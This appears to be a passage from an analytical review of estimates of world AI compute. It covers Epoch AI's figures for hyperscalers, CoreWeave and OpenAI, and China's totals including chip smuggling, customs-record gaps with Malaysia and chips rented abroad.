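CoreWeave publishes enough for a more detailed estimate. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, almost all of it for H100s and H200s, which works out to 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which grew from 360 to 850 megawatts. To convert the added 490 megawatts to chips, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China, with a delay that shrank from one quarter to about five weeks over the year. This gives about 247,000 new chips and a running fleet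 of 781,000 H100e.

Epoch then added chips that CoreWeave had probably bought for early 2026 but not yet installed, which brought the total to 852,000 H100e. (The methodology describes this addition as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals only make sense if the figure is in H100e.)

The 90% interval for CoreWeave's running fleet is 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, or about 3% either way. That is surprisingly narrow, given that nobody outside CoreWeave knows which chips it installed in 2025. Epoch checked the estimate by applying the compute per megawatt at Abilene to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, which gave 734,000 H100e. It took this as confirmation, although the figure is below the interval. A check against revenue is more reassuring. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

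### The results at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's stock. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the other four hyperscalers.

| Owner | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
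|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It includes chips smuggled to China, which Epoch has shown as a separate category since 30 April 2026.

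Epoch AI said in its newsletter that the five hyperscalers controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Its more recent figures for the same period are 71% and 63%. Most of the difference between the two sets probably comes from correcting an error.

### The "Other" category and the million chips counted twice

Epoch AI calculates its "Other" category by subtracting the Nvidia chips it has assigned to named owners from all the Nvidia chips sold. Epoch says that until 15 April 2026 it did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, so they were counted under both Oracle and "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

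The correction lowered the total but left the five hyperscalers' own figures unchanged, so their share rose. In the table above, they have about 14.2 million H100e, which is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the correct total of 20 million. This matches the change from "about two-thirds" to 71%.

"Other" is a remainder, so any error in a named owner's figure causes an equal and opposite error in "Other". If Epoch overestimates Meta's compute by 190,000 H100e, it underestimates "Other" by the same amount. "Other" also includes chips that Nvidia has delivered to xAI but that aren't yet running. It is therefore the least reliable category in the dataset, even though it holds more compute than Amazon.

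Most of it probably belongs to neoclouds. There are dozens besides CoreWeave, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States promote. These provided 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. But most of the projects are owned by companies, many of them neoclouds, so adding the two groups together would count some chips twice.

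The rest is spread among research organisations, such as the American national laboratories, and businesses that run their own AI hardware. Tesla, one of the few for which there is a figure, told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025, but did not explain how it had converted its chips to that unit.

### Which rankings are reliable

Microsoft's lead over Meta is fairly certain even if their intervals overlap, because both estimates are shares of the same Nvidia total, 21% for Microsoft and 13% for Meta. With those shares, Microsoft would be ahead whether Nvidia had sold 10 million or 16 million H100e by the end of 2025. Meta could be ahead only if the shares themselves were badly wrong.

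Google's lead over Microsoft has to be tested separately, because most of Google's compute doesn't depend on Nvidia's total. If there were only 3.1 million H100e of TPUs, the bottom of the interval, and Nvidia had sold 20% more than estimated, Google would still have about 4.3 million H100e. Microsoft would have about 4.1 million, even if all its chips came from Nvidia. Microsoft could only be first if the estimate of its share of Nvidia's sales were also too low.

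The order of Amazon and Meta is much less certain. Amazon is ahead by about 250,000 H100e, and one percentage point of Nvidia's total is 130,000, so moving one point from Amazon to Meta would reverse their order. Meta's own MTIA chips, which the dataset leaves out, could have a similar effect if they come close to the generous estimate of 200,000 H100e.

### TPUs that Google doesn't own

Assigning every TPU to Google worked through 2025 because Google kept the chips and rented them out. Anthropic then ordered $21 billion worth of its own TPUv7s from Broadcom. Epoch AI found no sign that Broadcom had delivered any in 2025, but Broadcom's remarks in March 2026 suggest that deliveries had begun by then.

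Broadcom spoke of one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, that would be roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, or 10–20% of the year's expected TPU production. They would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. A dataset that still assigned every TPU to Google would overstate Google's compute by that amount and omit Anthropic, one of the world's largest new owners.

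The value of the orders is a poor basis for estimating the number of chips. Dividing the $21 billion by these 600,000 chips gives $35,000 per chip, nearly three times what Google is thought to pay for the chip alone. Presumably the price includes servers and other equipment, or the orders cover more than the first gigawatt.

Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out through its cloud. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that it sells them for use in customers' own data centres and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google included these sales in its cloud revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. According to a Broadcom filing cited in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google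 TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Anthropic will "access" about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027. "Access" could mean buying or renting, so the filing alone doesn't show who will own the chips.

### Joint ventures, leases and guarantees

Even when a buyer is known, several companies can have a claim on the same data centre. xAI owns Colossus 2 jointly with outside investors, and Meta will share ownership of its planned Hyperion site in the same way. Epoch AI assigns all the chips at such a site to the technology company, so its figures are not meant for valuing a company's assets, according to its *FAQ*. A company that wholly owns a data centre can also use it as collateral for loans, which gives its lenders a claim on it.

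When a data centre is leased, the building and the chips in it can have different owners. The Abilene site belongs wholly or partly to the data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's. The site is named after OpenAI's Stargate project, but Epoch AI knows of no OpenAI ownership stake in it.

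Control is harder to assign at Lake Mariner, a cluster of data centres in New York State. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia’s Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business*, Google has guaranteed $3.2 billion for the project, whose developers will rent the computing power of thousands of Google's chips to Anthropic. Google designed the chips and bears part of the financial risk, the developers run the site, and Anthropic will decide what the chips compute. Epoch's rule for rented chips would favour assigning the chips to the developers if the developers own the hardware. CRN reports that Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Blackstone and Apollo to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, so many more cases like this are likely.

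## Estimating national totals: smuggled chips and customs records, April to October 2026

Epoch AI's ownership data measure a country's compute only as the chips its companies own. A country's compute can also mean the chips located there, or all the chips its companies can use, including those they rent abroad.

The choice of which chips to count matters most for China. Chinese companies had openly bought just over 1 million H100e by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips raise the total in China to perhaps 1.8 million, and rented chips could raise the total Chinese companies can use to almost 3 million.

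### China's total, part by part

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count every chip available to Chinese companies. The resulting article, *How Much Compute Does China Have*, divides the total into four parts.

| Part | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
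| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the legally imported computing capacity. They equal only 224,000 H100e because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed. This unit probably understates their usefulness, since the H20 has very fast memory and Zakaria thinks it may run trained models better than an H100. The other large groups are 116,000 H800s, 121,000 A800s and about 198,000 A100s that Chinese buyers acquired before the controls of October 2022.

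Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e. Designers other than Huawei and Cambricon together account for roughly 160,000 H100e. That is less than a quarter of the 710,000 in the deliberately generous estimate of what Epoch's sales data leave out, which makes the claim of over 90% world coverage seem more likely to be correct.

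Excluding the early A100s and chips from Cambricon and the smaller Chinese designers, the legal and domestic parts of the estimate total 1.1 million H100e. This matches the "just over 1 million" in the ownership data, which is expected because ChinaTalk used Epoch's counts for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two didn't compare notes until they had finished. Still, Zakaria is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten, so the close match must be partly luck.

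A reader commenting on the article mentioned a speech that allows another check. In it, a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rating gives 1.6 million H100s, and dividing by its 8-bit rating gives 800,000. The higher figure is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's first three parts add up to, but the comparison depends on which precision the official meant.

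### Diverted chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which Isabel Juniewicz published on 29 April. It covers chips and servers that smugglers physically moved into China in 2024 and 2025. Juniewicz estimated the total in two ways, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from chips reaching recipients in China.

For the first estimate, she collected 12 cases from indictments and press investigations. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of that computing capacity.

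The larger case concerns the server maker Supermicro. The US Justice Department accuses several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the other half were H100s or H200s, the total is:

80,000 × (0.5 × 2.53 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 141,000 H100e

The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company had no room for the servers it was buying and sent most of them on. The model therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

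The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e if 80% were B200s. Those chips could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia didn't inspect, so the model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

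### The correction for undetected smuggling

Journalists and prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, so the model scales up what they have found:

smuggled compute = compute in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Juniewicz assumes that the allegations are about 80% accurate, on top of the doubts about particular cases, and that about 25% of smuggling has been detected. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

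A simplified version of the formula uses fixed values. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others count, the known cases total 191,000 H100e. Multiplying that by 0.8 and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. The full model has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone is enough to produce nearly the whole interval.

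The detection rate is based on evidence from outside the chip trade, including estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and that 33% of corporate fraud is discovered. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals.

Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, which would make 25% too low as a share of volume. Dividing the volume in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases by 0.25 implies undetected smuggling equal to about six more schemes of their average size. That much smuggling may be spread across many small deals, or it may be under investigations that are still secret. For example, the Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

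New cases can also change the result abruptly. When the Supermicro indictment appeared, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### Resale inside China

For the second estimate, Juniewicz multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling the chips is legal there, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and talked to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Most deals were for dozens or hundreds of chips, but one was for 2,000.

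For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Some buyers bypass the market and arrange their own imports. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, so it divides by 0.82, which raises the total to 144,000.

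The model allows for much larger sellers during the 2025 H20 ban. The Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in about three months, and that one company had sold $400 million worth. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

The result for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The main weakness is the assumed number of chips per seller, which ranges over a factor of nearly 60. The method also counts some chips twice if brokers sell to one another.

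### The combined result of 660,000

Juniewicz then averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The median is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the compute in China. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that interval, smugglers would have supplied more of China's compute than legal imports and domestic production combined.

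The combined interval starts higher than either separate interval, which start at 180,000 and 230,000. That is reasonable only if the two models' errors are unrelated, but the models share some evidence. For instance, the Financial Times found that Supermicro servers were popular on the black market, and some of those servers may be the ones in the indictment.

Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. The diversion model's published percentiles, taken alone, imply roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is lower, so this claim is too strong unless the resale evidence is good.

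Two earlier estimates are available for comparison. One is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The other is from ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – | – |
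| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are close but far from independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. Their chip counts differ less than their computing capacities, because Juniewicz assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

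### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia long denied that smuggling was a problem. In 2025 it said "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. When The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched", according to Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*.

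Nvidia had replied more carefully to a 2024 Reuters investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, which found restricted chips in the tender documents of ten Chinese institutions. Nvidia said the tenders described products available before the restrictions and were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". A small fraction of Nvidia's sales can still be a large fraction of China's compute. The estimated 660,000 H100e are about 5% of all the computing capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

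Huang changed the company's position before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he testified, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His testimony settles that smuggling happens but doesn't establish its scale. Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling involving Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its inspections were blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

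A few days before the hearing, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had made a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, which received the rack in late 2025. Financing documents linked the rack to a site associated with a former Megaspeed executive. The discovery is good evidence of a route through Malaysia, but we can infer little from 72 chips about the 50,000 that Megaspeed can't account for.

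### What customs records can show

Vendors' sales records would have placed the Shanghai rack in Malaysia. Analysts can use customs records to trace hardware past its first buyer, but they face three main problems when they try to count AI chips this way.

The first is the breadth of the trade codes, which the OEC figures already showed. Nvidia classifies its servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. OEC uses neither code. The codes alone don't separate an AI server from a cheap laptop. An analyst who looks at only one code can therefore miss most of the hardware, but adding up all the codes brings in a lot of ordinary computing equipment.

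The second problem is that one processor can appear in customs records several times. It may leave Taiwan as a bare chip, arrive in a second country for assembly, and reach a third inside a server. Adding up these countries' imports counts it more than once, at a higher value each time. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that South Korea imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there, although it is one of the world's most important chip makers. Trade data record where a product crosses a border, which may have little to do with where a company designed it or where a customer will use it.

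Third, re-exports have to be subtracted from a country's imports, because hardware that arrives in Hong Kong or Singapore may stay there or leave within days.

False or incomplete declarations make these estimates harder. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched procurement and trade records for Nvidia chips by name. It found $13.4 million worth of chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That would buy only about 500 H100s at their 2024 price. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and they suggest that searching for chips by name finds very little of the trade.

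### The Malaysian gap

Researchers can compare two countries' records of the same trade even if the records don't name the chip. If a server is shipped from Malaysia to China, the exporter should declare it in Malaysia and the importer should declare it in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an index of its work on national compute, summarises such a comparison from September 2026, also by Juniewicz. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

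Smuggling is a plausible explanation because only the exporter has much reason to lie. An exporter in Malaysia who admits to sending restricted servers to China risks prosecution, while selling the same servers in China is legal. Malaysian customs officers have caught exporters making false declarations. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) describes a shipment of 30 AI servers, worth $12.2 million, that was declared as electric components at the free trade zone of the country's main airport in October 2026. Officials believed that a syndicate was about to send the servers to another Asian country, which they didn't name.

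There are also several innocent explanations:

- Malaysia may record a server as an export to Singapore or Hong Kong because it goes there first, while China records Malaysia as its origin.
- Malaysia's statistics may leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone.
- One country may classify the equipment as servers and the other as computer parts.
- Goods that leave in December and arrive in January fall in different years. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't.

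Timing and freight could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. The route through Singapore or Hong Kong is a much more likely explanation, because Malaysia has a large server industry close to Singapore. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's factory in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, can make up to 5,000 racks a month, and that Taiwan's Wiwynn also assembles servers in Johor. Many of these machines would have contained no restricted chips. Until April 2025, some could have contained H20s, which were still legal to sell to China.

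Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. Smugglers had less reason to use the route before 2023, so if the gap was already large then, the cause is probably a difference in accounting. If Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are too small to account for the missing $3.2 billion, indirect shipping can't be the main cause.

At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, servers worth $3.2 billion would contain around 180,000 H100e, just over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. Adding this figure to the known cases could count some chips twice. It also isn't an upper limit on smuggling through Malaysia, since some smugglers presumably make false declarations in China too.

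Malaysia imported far more than the $3.8 billion that China recorded. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), citing Taiwanese government data, puts GPU imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. This surge is much weaker evidence of smuggling than the gap between the two countries' records, because Malaysia was also building data centres quickly.

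### The AI Chip Imports dataset

Epoch AI applied customs records to the whole world in its AI Chip Imports dataset, which Lucio Melito and Juniewicz introduced on 27 October 2026. It combines the records with figures for domestic production, which never crosses a border. The underlying sum for each country is:

chips remaining in the country = imports − exports + domestic production

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% is in the rest of the world.

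The American figure depends mostly on imports, because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, while the Chinese figure depends much more on domestic production. Huawei's chips alone came to about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, or 3.5% of the world's stock, so an error in that count would affect China's total. That total includes smuggled servers only if someone declared them on arrival in China, as importers apparently did with at least part of the $3.8 billion from Malaysia.

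The dataset measures where chips are located, so its figure for the United States should also differ from the ownership data. The five American hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and other American companies owned some of the rest. Their combined share is higher than the 72% located in the United States, which suggests that American companies keep more chips abroad than foreign companies keep in the United States, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same period.

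### Why China's published share ranges from 5% to 15%

| Measure | China's share | Date or period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster census | 15% | March 2025 | Known clusters in China, by 16-bit speed |
| Ownership, official purchases | just over 5% | end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold openly to Chinese companies |
| Ownership plus smuggled chips | about 9% (7–14%) | end of 2025 | The row above plus Epoch's smuggling estimate |
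| AI Chip Imports | about 10% | since 2022 | Chips on Chinese soil, including domestic production |
| ChinaTalk | about 14% | April 2026 | Chips in China plus those rented abroad |

The census figure is high mainly because of its unit. Measured in H100e, China had about 11% of the combined American and Chinese total, close to the import figure. The remaining gap may be due partly to the date, since Epoch AI estimates that China's share has declined, and partly to uneven coverage.

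The increase from 5% to 9% comes entirely from the smuggling estimate. The range of 7% to 14% around the 9% figure reflects only the 90% interval for smuggled chips, with everything else treated as exact.

Cambricon and the smaller Chinese designers probably account for most of the remaining gap to 10%, since their roughly 200,000 H100e would add one percentage point. Together with official purchases of 1.1 million and 660,000 smuggled, that makes 1.96 million H100e, or 9.8% of 20 million. The match is encouraging but doesn't strongly confirm the smuggling estimate, because "about 10%" could mean anything from 9.5% to 10.5%, a range of 200,000 H100e, and the import data also run into 2026.

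That last difference will become more important because the United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China around the end of 2025. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If they were all H200s and all arrived, they would add about 900,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch expects Huawei to ship in all of 2026. But some approved chips may not have been delivered, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to let companies buy them.

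ChinaTalk's 14% is the only share in the table that includes rented chips, most of which the other measures assign to other countries.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, American export rules depended mostly on where a chip went rather than on who used it. Nvidia chips could sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

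In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarises. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had earlier rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, and registered one in Malaysia when Singapore tightened its controls. A server owner's customer list might therefore show only a local company.

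Estimates for the whole of China come mainly from ChinaTalk. In April 2026, Zakaria added up ranges for known overseas projects and scaled them up to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest known project was a cluster in Johor that ByteDance rents from Oracle. His median was 1.03 million H100e, more than a third of all the compute available to Chinese companies, but he called this part of the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

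ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, uses a new model and puts the share at only about a fifth. It estimates that rented clusters large enough to train the most advanced models hold roughly 1.2 million H100e, which would imply a total of about 6 million. Since the rented amount hasn't fallen, most of the drop in the share comes from a much higher estimate of what China has at home.

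The two estimates are hard to reconcile. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch's data-centre records, sites in Johor and nearby Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the rented total was 1.2 million H100e after that growth, it was only about 500,000 at the start of the year, which is below the lower end of Zakaria's interval. Either the April estimate was too high, or the new model leaves out many smaller rentals.

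ChinaTalk has also changed its view of what rented chips can be used for. In April, Zakaria thought that the delay in sending data over such distances probably ruled out large-scale training. A reader objected that distance was not a serious barrier and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data mattered more. By November, ChinaTalk was counting rented clusters as a third of the compute on which Chinese developers could train their most advanced models. The later view seems better, because developers can carry the training data abroad and connect the chips locally.

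Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. Two of them belong to DayOne, a data-centre company that gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance. Epoch mainly records large sites, so its data can't show how much compute Chinese companies rent in small amounts from neoclouds. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

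An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may produce better data, at least for officials. It requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Data centres that don't answer questions about their customers risk being treated as violators. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, without the new country licence if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The rule doesn't yet apply to data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there.

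## From owned chips to the compute available for training, September 2026

Leading American developers also rent much of their compute, so a list of chip owners shows little about what each developer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which transferred the use of about 280,000 H100e from one developer to another, though the chips stayed in Memphis and SpaceX still owned them. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own far more chips than the laboratories get. Google rents many of its chips to customers, and both Google and Meta use a large number to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

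Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset released on 9 September 2026, covers these four developers and SpaceXAI. It estimates how much running compute each has for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Chips that are briefly idle count as running.

Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Epoch AI includes the compute behind these sales in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out of OpenAI's because OpenAI does not. This compute makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total and could add as much as about 25% to OpenAI's, so counting it for both companies or for neither would widen OpenAI's lead.

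### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100-equivalents

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statements about its power capacity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), gave figures of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025, and argued that revenue had grown in step with compute. Epoch interprets the figures as year-end IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone.

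The next step is to convert power into chips. A megawatt supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are Blackwells, but about 340 if they are A100s. These figures allow for the power used by other computing equipment, which adds about 14% to the servers' power.

OpenAI doesn't publish which chips it uses. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling outside China about a quarter earlier. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive. Subtracting each year's estimate from the next shows what the model added:

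| Period | Power added | Compute added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | 283,000 H100e | 708 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 1,357,000 H100e | 1,044 |
| Total | 1,900 MW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

OpenAI's 2023 fleet was a mix of A100s and H100s. Nearly all the chips added in 2024 were Hoppers. (The figure of 708 is slightly above an H100's 690 because Epoch assumes that OpenAI had about 3% more power than it reported.) In 2025, roughly two-thirds of the new power went to Blackwell chips. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 to 386,000 and then about 1.7 million H100e, while its power grew 9.5-fold.

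The 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Changing one input at a time from its median to either end of its range shows how much each input contributes to that width.

| Input | 90% range | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 gigawatts | ±34 MW | ±2% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 0.90–1.20 times | −13% to +15% |
| Power of the computers or of the whole building | 0.73–1.05 times | −26% to +6% |
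| Allowance for other computing equipment | 1.00–1.35 times | −16% to +14% |
| Delay between a chip's sale and its use | 0.5–2 quarters | −17% to +16% |

Epoch gives a 10% chance that OpenAI quoted the power of whole buildings, including cooling. In that case the fleet could be as small as about 1 million H100e. The delay before chips start running also affects the estimate, because Nvidia was moving from Hopper to a newer generation that provides more compute per megawatt. If the delay was two quarters, more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Hoppers.

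A separate calculation from spending supports the result. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing its spending rate at the end of 2025 by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power estimate. This is a good check because the two methods share few inputs. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch prefers the power figures because the spending method requires converting annual spending into a rate on one particular day.

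### Weaker evidence for the other four

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest of the rest to estimate, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Memphis sites. Colossus 1 and the first block of Colossus 2 had 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and rented chips probably added about 61,000, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI published that figure at launch. Epoch AI's documentation now gives 635,000, to account for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second block was already running.

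The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI was promoting its compute lead to investors, so it had a reason to choose a low number. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, drew about half of this power and that Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977, drew the rest, which gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e. The mix of chips has little effect on this estimate, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers it by 15%.

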